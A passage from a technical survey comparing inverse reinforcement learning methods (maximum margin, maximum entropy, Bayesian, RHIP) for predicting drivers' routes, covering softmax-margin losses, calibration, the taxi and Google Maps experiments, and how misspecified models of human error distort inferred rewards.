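The sum runs over all paths y. κ sets the size of the required margin, and β controls how closely the first term follows the single best path. With κ = 0 and β = 1, the formula is the negative log-likelihood of the maximum entropy model. With κ = 1, it approaches the plain hinge as β goes to infinity. For N paths, the first term is at least the maximum of w · f(y) + κL(y) and exceeds it by at most (log N)/β, which goes to zero as β grows.

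With κ = 1 and β = 1, the formula is the softmax-margin loss. *Softmax-Margin CRFs* (Gimpel and Smith, 2010) described this loss for structured prediction in general, after speech recognition researchers had introduced a similar method. *Entropy and Margin Maximization for Structured Output Learning* (Pletscher, Ong and Buhmann, 2010) also presented a loss that includes both extremes as special cases.

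For the commuter's two routes, with a disagreement loss of 1 and no penalty on the weights, the fitted gaps are:

| Loss | p = 0.51 | p = 0.70 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (κ = 0, β = 1) | 0.04 | 0.85 | 4.60 |
| Softmax-margin (κ = 1, β = 1) | 0.07 | 1.43 | 5.59 |
| κ = 1, β = 10 | 0.68 | 1.03 | 1.46 |
| Plain hinge (κ = 1, β → ∞) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared hinge (not in the family) | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

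At every finite β the gap increases with p, so someone who knows κ and β can recover p. The differences shrink as β grows and disappear in the limit. In the three-route example, the softmax-margin loss puts the 40% route ahead by about 0.40. With β = 10 its lead is about 0.07, and in the limit the routes tie. The hard maximum in the plain hinge therefore prevents it from expressing degrees of suboptimality. The margin is not the cause, since the softmax-margin loss also includes one.

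Compared with the likelihood, the intermediate settings gain sensitivity to the cost of mistakes. The likelihood treats a slight detour and a disastrous one alike if they have the same reward. Gimpel and Smith show that the softmax-margin loss equals the negative log-likelihood plus an extra term,

log E[exp(L(y))],

where E is the average over paths drawn from the model. This term is never smaller than the model's expected disagreement. Lowering the softmax-margin loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the log loss and the expected disagreement added together. Compared with the hinge, the loss gains a smooth gradient and a probability for each path. It remains convex, whereas minimising the expected disagreement directly is generally not a convex problem.

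The extra computation is small if L is a sum of per-step losses. Gimpel and Smith treat L as extra features with fixed weights, used only during training. In a deterministic road network, this would mean running the maximum entropy method's backward and forward passes on the loss-augmented reward, whereas maximum margin planning needs only a call to the planner.

Gimpel and Smith compared the losses on the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the system's answers that are correct with the share of the true names it finds. On the test data, softmax-margin scored 85.84, the likelihood 85.46 and the plain hinge 85.28. Softmax-margin's leads over the likelihood and the hinge were small but statistically significant. Direct minimisation of the expected cost scored 85.59, which was not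 significantly different from softmax-margin's score.

In *Training a Log-Linear Parser with Loss Functions via Softmax-Margin*, Auli and Lopez applied the method to a program that analyses the grammar of sentences. They multiplied the disagreement loss by a factor that plays the role of κ, and tried several values for it. Their best version improved on likelihood training by more than 0.8 points of F-measure, a score of the same kind. Pletscher and colleagues also report that their combined loss can improve accuracy. In the two language tasks each sentence has one accepted answer, so these results do not show how well the method handles a demonstrator who takes different routes on different days.

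The margin distorts the probabilities for such a demonstrator. If the demonstrator takes route A on 7 of 10 trips, the softmax-margin gap is 1.43. A learner that puts this gap into the usual formula, 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), would predict route A 81% of the time instead of 70%.

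## Predicting behaviour with calibrated probabilities

A navigation system that only suggests the commuter's usual route makes the same suggestion whether it puts the chance of route A at 70% or 81%, but other uses need the probability itself. Ziebart and colleagues proposed warning drivers about traffic on their route without asking where they are going, managing a hybrid car's battery, and adjusting the temperature at home before the driver arrives. A program that turns on the heating has to weigh the cost of heating an empty house against the chance that the driver is on her way home.

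A model of behaviour may therefore need to identify the most likely path, give every path a probability, or give probabilities that match how often people take each path. If someone takes route A on 7 trips out of 10 and route B on the rest, a model that gives A a probability of 99% and B 1% does the first two, but its probabilities are badly wrong. Maximum margin planning only identifies a path. Maximum entropy IRL also gives every path a probability, but those probabilities have to be checked against data to see whether they match real frequencies.

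### Log probability and calibration

The usual score for probabilistic forecasts is the average log probability. For each trip, the researcher takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the path the driver actually took, and then averages over trips. The score is never above zero, and higher is better. If the commuter takes A on a share p of her trips and the model gives A a probability of q, the expected score is

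p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The derivative of the expected log score with respect to the forecast q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals the true probability p. No other forecast scores better on average, so statisticians call the score proper. For p = 0.7, the average score is −0.61 for a forecast of 70%, −0.65 for 81%, −0.69 for 50% and −1.39 for 99%.

The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), is also proper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the Brier score lies between 0 and 1, while the log score has no such limit. A single trip along a path to which the model assigned zero probability makes the average log probability minus infinity.

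A path's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its turns, so long trips score lower than short ones even under a perfect model. A score of −7 therefore means little unless we compare it with another model's score on the same trips, with the same set of possible paths.

Calibration is a separate property. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper about reward models for software agents, defines it formally: among all the cases in which the model's forecast is α, the event must happen in a share α. Because exact forecasts rarely repeat, researchers sort them into bins and compute the expected calibration error,

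ECE = Σ (share of forecasts in the bin) × |observed frequency − average forecast|,

where the sum runs over the bins.

A model can have a good log score without being calibrated. Suppose half of all mornings are wet, and the commuter takes route A on 90% of dry mornings and 50% of wet ones. A forecaster who ignores the weather and always says 70% is perfectly calibrated and scores −0.61. Another, who says 97% on dry mornings and 50% on wet ones, is overconfident on dry mornings, with an overall calibration error of 3.5 percentage points, yet scores −0.54. The best possible score, from forecasts of 90% and 50%, is −0.51. The log score depends both on calibration and on how well a forecaster tells easy cases from hard ones, so a forecaster who is better at the second can score higher despite being less well calibrated.

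Training with a proper score does not guarantee calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says calibration can fail because of limited training data, imperfect optimisation, overly simple models or changes in the data, and concludes that developers must check it on held-out data.

Maximum entropy IRL matches its expected feature counts to the demonstrated ones, so if left turns are a feature, it predicts the right total number of left turns over the training trips. Its probabilities for individual choices can still be wrong. Suppose route A saves one minute on half of the trips and three minutes on the other half, and the commuter takes it 90% of the time in both cases, perhaps out of habit. A model whose only feature is travel time matches the total minutes when it gives each minute saved a weight of about 1.02. It predicts route A 73% of the time when A saves one minute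 and 96% of the time when it saves three. Both forecasts are miscalibrated, even though no other weight would give the model a better log score.

### The taxi experiment

Ziebart and colleagues compared the margin, action and path models using GPS records they collected from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, at all times of day. The records covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The researchers used a statistical filter to match the scattered GPS readings to roads, then split the records wherever a taxi stopped for long enough, which gave about 13,000 trips. After discarding unsuitable trips, they used 20% of the rest (roughly 1,850 trips) for training and 80% (7,403 trips) for testing.

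The 22 features described the type of each road, its speed, its number of lanes and the turns between roads. One set of weights represented all 25 drivers, so a predicted probability applies to the fleet as a whole rather than to any one driver.

Each model received the start and end of a test trip and predicted the path between them. The researchers measured how much of the distance the predicted path shared with the real one, and on how many trips the two shared at least 90%. The baseline was a model with no learning that chose the fastest route given the speed of each road.

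| Model | Distance matched | Trips matched to at least 90% | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that maximum entropy was significantly better than every other model on each measure. It matched at least 90% of the route on about 475 more of the 7,403 trips than maximum margin planning did. On this measure, maximum entropy improved on the travel-time baseline by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for maximum margin planning.

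The two matching columns score only the most likely path. Maximum margin planning was designed to predict that path, so the result counts against the method more than a comparison of probabilities would. However, its performance depends on settings such as the disagreement loss and the penalty on the weights, and Ziebart and colleagues do not report how they chose them.

The action model appears twice because label bias can make its most likely path differ from its lowest-cost path. Using the learned weights in an ordinary planner gave slightly better predictions than using the model's own probabilities.

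In the last column, maximum entropy scores 1.06 higher than the action model. If the logarithms are natural, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the paths drivers took was about 2.9 times the action model's. Both means were small, about 1 in 940 for maximum entropy and 1 in 2,700 for the action model, because there are many ways to cross a city.

The paper's text describes these scores as measuring the probability of paths in the training set, but the table's caption refers to withheld paths. This discrepancy probably doesn't matter for the ranking. By a common rule of thumb, average log probability drops from training to new data by roughly the number of weights divided by the number of training trips. Here that is 22/1,850, or about 0.01, far less than the gap of 1.06.

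A more serious uncertainty is which paths the models assigned probability to. Ziebart and colleagues trained maximum entropy on a restricted class of reasonably good paths, but they do not say whether both models used the same class when they were scored. If the action model also had to spread its probability over unreasonable paths, that would explain part of its lower score. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes the taxi study's method as re-ranking about five candidate routes, but the scores are too low for so few routes. Zero weights make five routes equally likely and give a score of −1.61, and fitted weights should do at least as well. For an average of −6.85, a typical set must have held more than 900 paths.

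Ziebart and colleagues showed that maximum entropy predicted drivers' paths better than the action model did and gave the observed paths more probability. They did not show whether the maximum entropy probabilities were accurate, because they did not publish a calibration curve, which would plot how often drivers took a street when the model gave it a probability of, say, 30%.

### Parsers and simulated driving

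A second comparison comes from parsing, the grammatical analysis of sentences. *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2008) treats parsing as a Markov decision process. A state is a partly built tree of phrases, an action applies a grammar rule to extend it, and the reward is the rule's score. The demonstrations are trees from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with their grammatical analyses. A learner must find 3,392 scores under which the correct tree has the highest total.

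Neu and Szepesvári trained parsers with five IRL methods: Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, a related method with multiplicative updates, maximum margin planning, maximum entropy, and their own policy matching. Policy matching adjusts the reward until a Boltzmann policy chooses the demonstrated actions as often as the expert did. They evaluated the parsers by the F1 score of the predicted phrases. The experiments took about 30,000 hours of computing time.

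On the standard test section of the treebank, and with a penalty on the weights, policy matching scored 88.58, maximum margin planning 88.11 and maximum entropy 87.69. The researchers then repeated the comparison with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. Without a penalty, the averages were:

| Method | F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 88.45 | 0.78 |
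| Maximum entropy | 88.28 | 0.63 |
| Policy matching | 88.26 | 1.07 |

The differences among these three were not statistically significant, and adding a penalty did not change that. Neu and Szepesvári concluded that results from a single test section can mislead. Maximum margin planning also trained faster, taking about 8 hours for 100 passes through the data, compared with 13 for maximum entropy.

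Given this result, the taxi experiment cannot show that maximum entropy is always better at predicting the best output. One plausible reason it had no such advantage in parsing is that each sentence in the treebank has a single accepted tree, so a learner loses little by ignoring how much the demonstrated choices vary. The maximum entropy method was also approximate here, because it summed over only the 50 best trees for each sentence. Neu and Szepesvári scored only the trees, not the probabilities, and they remark that a good parser does not need to reproduce the distribution over paths.

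*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) tested IRL methods on people driving in a simulator. The road had three lanes of steadily moving traffic, and the driver could change lanes and go up to four times as fast as the other vehicles. The drivers followed a given policy of driving as fast as possible, but at no more than double the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. Because the researchers had specified the reward behind this policy, they could measure how much value a learned policy lost under it.

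Their own method combined the maximum entropy model with a Gaussian process, which can learn a reward that is not a weighted sum of features. From the human demonstrations, it learned the intended behaviour more accurately than the earlier methods, especially on new stretches of road. Maximum margin planning, LEARCH and several other margin methods did consistently worse than the three leading methods, and their results appear only in the supplementary tables.

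The comparison does not cleanly separate the two families. One of the three leaders, FIRL, is a margin method that constructs nonlinear features. The police rule links speed to the distance from a police vehicle, so no weighted sum of the basic features can express it, and Levine and colleagues say they deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear methods. In another experiment, on a simulated grid, the demonstrations came from the maximum entropy model, which favoured methods that use that model. FIRL learned an overly complicated reward in that experiment, under which the imperfect demonstrations would have been optimal.

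Levine and colleagues scored only the best deterministic policy for each learned reward, because scoring probabilistic policies would have been unfair to margin methods, which were not designed for such policies. The experiment therefore does not test predicted probabilities. Their method performed similarly with human and synthetic demonstrations, which they take as a sign that the maximum entropy model describes human errors reasonably well. This evidence is indirect, since two kinds of error can do similar damage to a learned reward without occurring at similar rates.

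Margin methods may need fewer demonstrations in some settings. Hengel's master's thesis, *Long-Term Motion Prediction in Traffic* (2020), compared several methods on synthetic cost maps. LEARCH needed the fewest demonstrations and maximum entropy needed the most.

### Routes in Google Maps

The largest comparison used Google Maps trips recorded in active navigation mode. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes a worldwide road network of about 200 million states, and a dataset of 110 million training trips and 10 million validation trips. Its main comparison of methods covers nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Syracuse, with 360,000 validation trips. Since the drivers were using navigation, some of their choices may reflect the app's suggestions as well as their own preferences.

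The researchers tested three methods: LEARCH, a margin method; the maximum a posteriori version of Bayesian IRL, which uses the action model; and maximum entropy. They combined each with four kinds of reward: a weighted sum of features, a small neural network, a separate adjustable weight for every road segment, and a neural network plus segment weights. They also tested a new method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), which includes the other three as special cases.

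The table gives the share of car trips on which the model's best route matched the real one exactly. The numbers in brackets are average negative log probabilities, so lower is better.

| Reward | Margin | Bayesian | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 42.4% | 45.2% (3.93) | 45.2% (4.44) | 45.5% (3.93) |
| Neural network | 42.4% | 46.2% (3.62) | 45.4% (3.73) | 46.3% (3.59) |
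| Segment weights | 48.5% | 49.0% (26.84) | 49.2% (26.75) | 49.3% (26.75) |
| Network and segment weights | 46.8% | 49.9% (2.97) | 50.1% (2.89) | 50.3% (2.88) |

The margin method came last with every kind of reward. With a plain weighted sum, it did slightly worse than the 42.7% of trips matched by using travel times with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The same ranking held for mopeds and other two-wheelers, where the best margin result was 52.3%, compared with 55.5% for Bayesian IRL, 54.9% for maximum entropy and 55.6% for RHIP.

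The gap depends heavily on the reward. With segment weights alone, maximum entropy led the margin method by only 0.7 percentage points, though with 360,000 trips that is still too large to be chance. The choice of reward often mattered more than the choice of loss. For example, a margin method with segment weights predicted car routes better than maximum entropy with a neural network.

Neither of the two older probabilistic methods was clearly better than the other. Maximum entropy had led the action model by 2.6 percentage points on the taxi trips (for matches of at least 90%), but in the Google data, which method did better depended on the reward and the type of vehicle.

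Segment weights can improve the predicted best path while making the probabilities much worse. Adding them to maximum entropy in place of a weighted sum raised accuracy from 45.2% to 49.2%, but the negative log probability rose from 4.44 to 26.75. The geometric mean probability of the real route therefore fell from about 1 in 85 to about 1 in 400 billion. This makes segment weights preferable only for applications that need a route without probabilities.

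The scale of the costs may be one cause. All the models start from the hand-tuned costs, and the penalty on segment weights keeps most of those weights at zero, so most costs stay at their starting values. Those values may rank routes well but be far too large or too small for the Boltzmann formula. A few trips with extremely low probabilities could also account for much of the average. Adding the neural network, which can adjust every cost, lowered the score to 2.89.

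RHIP relates the older methods through a planning horizon, H. It starts from the value of the best path from each point to the destination, which an ordinary planner can compute. It then applies the soft-maximum equations of the maximum entropy method H times. In the resulting model, the driver chooses probabilistically for the next H steps and then follows the best path.

- With H = 0, the driver simply follows the best path, as in maximum margin planning (once the disagreement loss is part of the reward).
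- With H = 1, the driver chooses an action according to the best path that follows it, as in Ramachandran and Amir's model.
- With infinite H, every possible continuation counts, as in maximum entropy.

In the earlier example with three equally good paths, a horizon of 1 gives path 3 a probability of one half, while a horizon of 2 already gives each path one third.

RHIP was most accurate with a horizon of 10, and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that people may consider all the options for the next part of a trip and approximate the rest. The evidence that RHIP improves accuracy is fairly weak, however. Its lead over the next-best method was 0.23 percentage points for cars (p = 0.051) and 0.18 for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). The researchers call both significant, using a threshold just above the larger p-value instead of the conventional 0.05.

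The final worldwide model increased the share of exactly matched car routes by 15.9% relative to the hand-tuned costs. The probabilities help with training, but in use the model returns only the highest-reward route.

### Fitting a temperature after training

Neither road study gives a log probability for its margin method. Supporters of margins reply that you can get one by putting the learned weights into the Boltzmann formula and choosing the inverse temperature β that makes a set of held-out trips most probable. This needs little extra data because only one number has to be fitted. John Platt proposed a similar correction for support vector machines in 1999, with an added constant, and researchers still use it. *WildReward* (2026), which trains models to score chatbot answers, converts the score gap between two answers into a probability with σ(a × gap + b), where σ is the logistic function.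 With a and b fitted on half of the data, the calibration error on the other half was less than 3%.

The correction works well when only the scale is wrong. If the commuter takes route A on 7 of 10 trips, the plain hinge gives a gap of 1, and β = 0.85 turns this into the correct 70%. The softmax-margin loss gives a gap of 1.43, which implies 81%, and β = 0.59 brings this down to 70%.

But a temperature multiplies every gap by the same number, so it cannot separate choices whose gaps are equal after training. The commuter in the earlier example takes route A 55% of the time when it saves a minute and 95% of the time when it saves a turn. If the two kinds of trip are equally common, the plain hinge gives weights of (1, 1), so both gaps are 1. The best temperature then gives A a probability of 75% on every trip. This forecast is calibrated, since she takes A on 75% of all trips, but it does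 not distinguish trips where she is nearly indifferent from trips where she is almost certain. Its log score is −0.56, compared with −0.44 for the likelihood's weights of (0.20, 2.94), which recover both frequencies.

The problem would show up after new roadworks, but not in a calibration test on similar trips. When route A is a minute slower but has one turn fewer, the weights (1, 1) produce a tie, so the predicted probability is 50% at every temperature. The likelihood gives a probability of about 94% that she will take A. With three or more routes, changing the temperature also cannot break ties under the hinge. For example, if the shares are 60%, 30% and 10% and the last two routes are tied, the best temperature gives 60%, 20% and 20%.

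Other corrections that use only the score have the same limit. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recalibrates preference models by histogram binning, which replaces all the forecasts in a bin with the frequency observed there. Two kinds of trip with the same score fall into the same bin, so they always get the same forecast. An engineer could let the correction depend on the features too, adjusting minutes and turns separately. In the Boltzmann formula, this amounts to refitting the weights by maximum likelihood, so the preferences would come from the held-out trips and the margin training would contribute little.

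Temperature scaling works much better with the squared hinge. In the same example, the squared hinge gives weights of (0.1, 0.9), so the gaps differ. The best inverse temperature is about 3.2, which yields probabilities of 58% and 95%, close to the true 55% and 95%. During the roadworks, the scaled model predicts route A about 93% of the time. Whether a margin-trained cost can become a good probability model therefore depends on the hinge used in training and how varied the choices are.

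On a road network, turning costs into probabilities also takes more computation, because it requires the sum over paths that maximum margin planning avoids during training. Loops can make that sum infinite at some temperatures. At the earlier junction with three loops, each with a cost of 1, the sum is finite only if 3 × exp(−β) is below 1, which requires β above about 1.10. No temperature matches a driver who behaves more randomly than this limit allows, unless the model excludes repeated loops.

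Maximum entropy models can also need temperature adjustments. The Google researchers tried temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 for their maximum entropy and Bayesian models. They did not publish probabilities for a margin-trained cost with a fitted temperature, which would have tested the reply directly on real routes.

### Calibration in recent reward models

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 measure calibration directly, mostly for rewards learned from comparisons between two items. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one item is the logistic function of its score minus the other's. Calibration is easier to check here than in route prediction because each comparison has only two possible outcomes.

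*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors, Brier scores and reliability diagrams for five methods on benchmark tasks. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average forecast, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC had the lowest calibration error. The diagrams show only half of the probability range because the data set always lists the preferred item second.

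Accuracy and calibration can improve together. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a baseline language model chose the better answer 69.56% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and had a calibration error of 26.72%. The best version of the paper's method had 90.90% accuracy and a calibration error of 5.18%. Both humans and the AI model GPT-4o checked the correct labels, so the result measures agreement with verified judgements rather than how often different people would choose each answer.

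*CHARM* (2025) comes closer to human frequencies by using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The ratings imply how often one chatbot should beat another, and the paper compares these win rates with those implied by a reward model's scores. Its correction brought the two sets of win rates closer, including for two chatbots not used in the calibration. This tests average win rates between chatbots, which a reward model could get right while giving poor probabilities for individual answers.

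*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught people a reward function and then asked for their preferences, so its data pair real human choices with a known reward. It computed the likelihood of those choices under Boltzmann models with a range of scaling parameters, which play the role of β. The likelihood shows which preference model fits the choices better, but a calibration curve for the same data would also show whether people chose the higher-reward option as often as the model predicted.

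A researcher could run the same kind of check on drivers' routes. They could pick an event, such as crossing a particular bridge, collect the model's forecasts for many held-out trips, group similar forecasts, and compare each group with how often the drivers on those trips crossed the bridge.

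## When the assumed model of human error is wrong

A model can predict a driver's routes accurately and still infer the wrong reasons for them. Maximum entropy and Bayesian methods usually rely on the Boltzmann model, in which mistakes are random and become exponentially rarer as they get worse. With two routes and β = 1, the driver takes the route with lower reward about 27% of the time if the difference is 1, about 12% of the time if it is 2, and about once in 22,000 trips if it is 10. A learner that observes a choice as bad as the last one will usually infer that it was not a mistake.

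Real errors often push choices in a consistent direction. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, cite research showing that people overvalue rewards that come soon and overestimate their control over chance events. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that a perfect Boltzmann chooser must know the exact value of every option, so the model does not describe someone who lacks the time or ability to work those values out.

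### Reliability and the scale of the reward

Assuming the wrong β does little harm. The driver's choices depend only on the product of β and the reward, so a wrong β rescales the inferred reward but leaves the best route the same. Watching the driver on new roads cannot separate β from the scale of the reward either, because doubling the reward doubles the value of every plan on every map. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the same holds for the soft-optimal policies of maximum causal entropy.

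The scale matters when a learner compares people. If one driver takes route A on 70% of trips and another on 95%, the products β × d are 0.85 and 2.94. The second driver may care about the difference 3.5 times as much or be 3.5 times as careful. To distinguish these explanations, the learner needs an outside assumption, for example that a one-dollar toll reduces both drivers' reward by the same amount.

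The value of β also matters when a prior fixes the likely size of the reward, because the reward cannot then rescale freely to compensate for a wrong β. In gridworld tests, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found that slightly underestimating the expert's reliability worked better than overestimating it, especially with little data. This is probably because, with a high β, each mistake counts as strong evidence against the true reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β for people's comparisons of language-model answers so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less, which requires a way to identify those judgements.

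### The habitual detour

Suppose the commuter takes route B every morning out of habit. It is a minute longer than route A and has one more turn, and she would rather avoid both. A learner that allows any weights will infer that she likes delay and turns. Maximum margin planning with a required margin of 2 returns weights of (−1, −1), and maximum entropy with a penalty of λ = 0.5 returns about (−0.52, −0.52).

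Observing more mornings only makes the learner more confident. After ten mornings on route B, a Bayesian learner that starts with a standard normal prior on each weight assigns a probability of less than one in a thousand to w₁ + w₂ being positive.

An engineer might rule out this reading by requiring both weights to be at least zero. Both methods then return (0, 0), because any positive weight would make her choice look worse. These weights imply that she is indifferent between the routes. Two signs suggest that something is wrong. The maximum entropy model predicts that she takes route B half of the time, but she always takes it, and in the max-margin method each trip has a slack equal to the full margin. But the same signs would appear if she took route B for a coffee shop that the model leaves out.

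The habit can also distort what the learner infers from her other trips. Suppose half of the recorded trips are her commute and half are unfamiliar journeys that offer the same saving of one minute and one turn. She takes the better route on 90% of the unfamiliar journeys but never on her commute. Over all trips, she takes it only 45% of the time, so all three methods score the longer route higher. The better route's score minus the longer route's is −0.20 with the likelihood and, with a margin of 1, −0.10 with the squared hinge and −1 with the plain hinge.

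Adding a feature for familiar roads corrects the predictions. With only a slight penalty on the weights, w₁ + w₂ comes close to ln 9, or about 2.20, and the weight on familiarity accounts for the commute. However, the fitted weights don't show whether she values familiar roads or takes them out of a habit that a navigation system should help her break. Trying another route can supply the missing information, as it did for some London commuters during the Underground strike, provided people choose better once they have tried both.

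### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They model a person as a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The learner in their argument already knows what the person would do in every state, so further observation cannot help identify the reward.

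They then ask whether a preference for simple explanations would pick out a sensible pair. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they construct three pairs that fit any behaviour. Applied to the commuter, these are:

- She has a reward of zero everywhere, and her planner takes route B whatever the reward is.
- She gets a reward of 1 for each action she in fact takes, and her planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
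- She gets a reward of −1 for each action she takes, and her planner always picks the worst action.

The first two pairs correspond to the indifference and the liking for detours that the learners inferred above. All three pairs are close to the minimum complexity. A short program can build them from her behaviour alone, and no pair that fits can be much simpler than that behaviour, because running the planner on the reward reproduces it. Reversing both the reward and the planner of a sensible pair also adds almost nothing to its complexity, so simplicity cannot distinguish what she wants from the exact opposite.

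This argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one designed for the purpose could give the sensible pair the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also offer only qualitative reasons to think the sensible pair is more complex than the three above, such as that it must specify the strength of every bias. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share many of these beliefs, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

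*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies a person whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero as she learns. In general, an observer can recover only her preferred action in each state. If we assume that she follows the Boltzmann model, in which worse mistakes are rarer, the observer can also bound the error in the inferred reward. The observer infers how strongly she prefers one action to another from this assumed link between how bad a mistake is and how often she makes it.

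### Which wrong models preserve the preferences

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors in the model of behaviour a learner can tolerate. Their learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that, under its assumed model, reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. They judge success by whether this reward has the same best policies as the true one or, under a second standard, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

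| Assumed model | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Only if the model is correct | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann | If the most frequent actions in each state are the best ones | Only if nothing but β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only if nothing but the weight on entropy is wrong |

The Boltzmann model is therefore much more robust than the assumption of optimal behaviour. A commuter's choices still reveal the best route if she takes it most often, even when her errors do not follow the exponential formula. The commuter who takes a detour out of habit does not meet this condition. A wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can change the best policies under all three models, although Skalse and Abate expect small errors of this kind to do limited damage.

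The condition about frequent actions protects a learner only if its rewards are flexible enough to fit the behaviour exactly. Suppose a minute matters more to the commuter than a turn, but she can count turns on a map and often misjudges minutes. She picks the better route 95% of the time when it saves a turn, 60% when it saves a minute, and 60% when it saves a minute but adds a turn. She usually makes the better choice in each case, but no pair of weights reproduces all three percentages. If the cases are equally common, maximizing the likelihood gives weights of about 1.13 for a minute and 1.35 for a turn, so a turn wrongly appears to matter more. The squared hinge gives the same wrong order, with weights of 0.5 and 0.6.

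Short-sighted planning can mislead a Boltzmann learner in a similar way. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a gridworld example in which a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because a more distant one is beyond that range. A Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one. The paper also reports tests on random MDPs and a driving task. When the learner was given the correct model of the person's irrationality, its results differed between kinds of irrationality, but these differences were far smaller than the harm from always assuming the Boltzmann model.

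### How much a small error matters

A model of human behaviour will never be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove one positive and one negative result on this question. They measure the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log score a forecaster loses by using the assumed model instead of the true one.

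Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state and under every reward, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person departs from the model only in very narrow bands around the demonstrated actions. In their example, the probability density in such a band is a billion times higher for some rewards than the assumed model allows. The band is too narrow to affect the overall distribution much, but maximum likelihood depends on the density at those points. They consider this case contrived and unlikely in practice.

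Their positive result is a bound:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The average covers only the states the person visits, and the divergence needs to be small only under her true reward. The bound requires that a single reward fits the data best, and that the log-likelihood curves downwards by at least c in every direction, for both the true and the assumed behaviour.

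The commuter's choice between A and B does not meet this requirement. Her choice depends only on w₁ + w₂, so the likelihood does not change when one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount. A model with a single weight can meet the requirement. If route A saves one minute and the weight is capped so that A's probability stays between 5% and 95%, c is 0.0475. A divergence of 0.01 then guarantees only that the typical error in the weight is below about 0.65. A pure habit also breaks the conditions, because if someone takes route B whatever she wants, her true likelihood does not depend on her reward.

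In their experiments, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model of the human produced small errors in the inferred reward. The gridworld demonstrators underestimated how often moves go wrong or gave too little weight to the future. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, simulated pilots misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning. The researchers also recorded ten people playing, many of whom crashed because they did not account properly for gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. The inferred reward improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of this imitation into the learner's model.

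These tests avoid the hardest part of the problem. Each has only one unknown number, either the size of the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad, so there is little room for ambiguity. The improved models of the human players were also blends that included the correct model. Researchers who add a new bias to their model have no such guarantee that the change makes it more accurate.

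Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude more pessimistically that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They object that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often the curvature condition holds. They also object to measuring reward error by the distance between parameters, since two rewards can be close together yet rank policies in opposite orders. Their own measure is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The two papers disagree mainly about which conditions are realistic. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences.

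### Demonstrators with a declared level of suboptimality

Kim and colleagues avoid a model of errors altogether by keeping every reward that satisfies the bound declared for each demonstrator. If εₖ is the most that demonstrator k may lose compared with the best policy, the condition on a reward r is

(max over d of r · d) − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ for every k.

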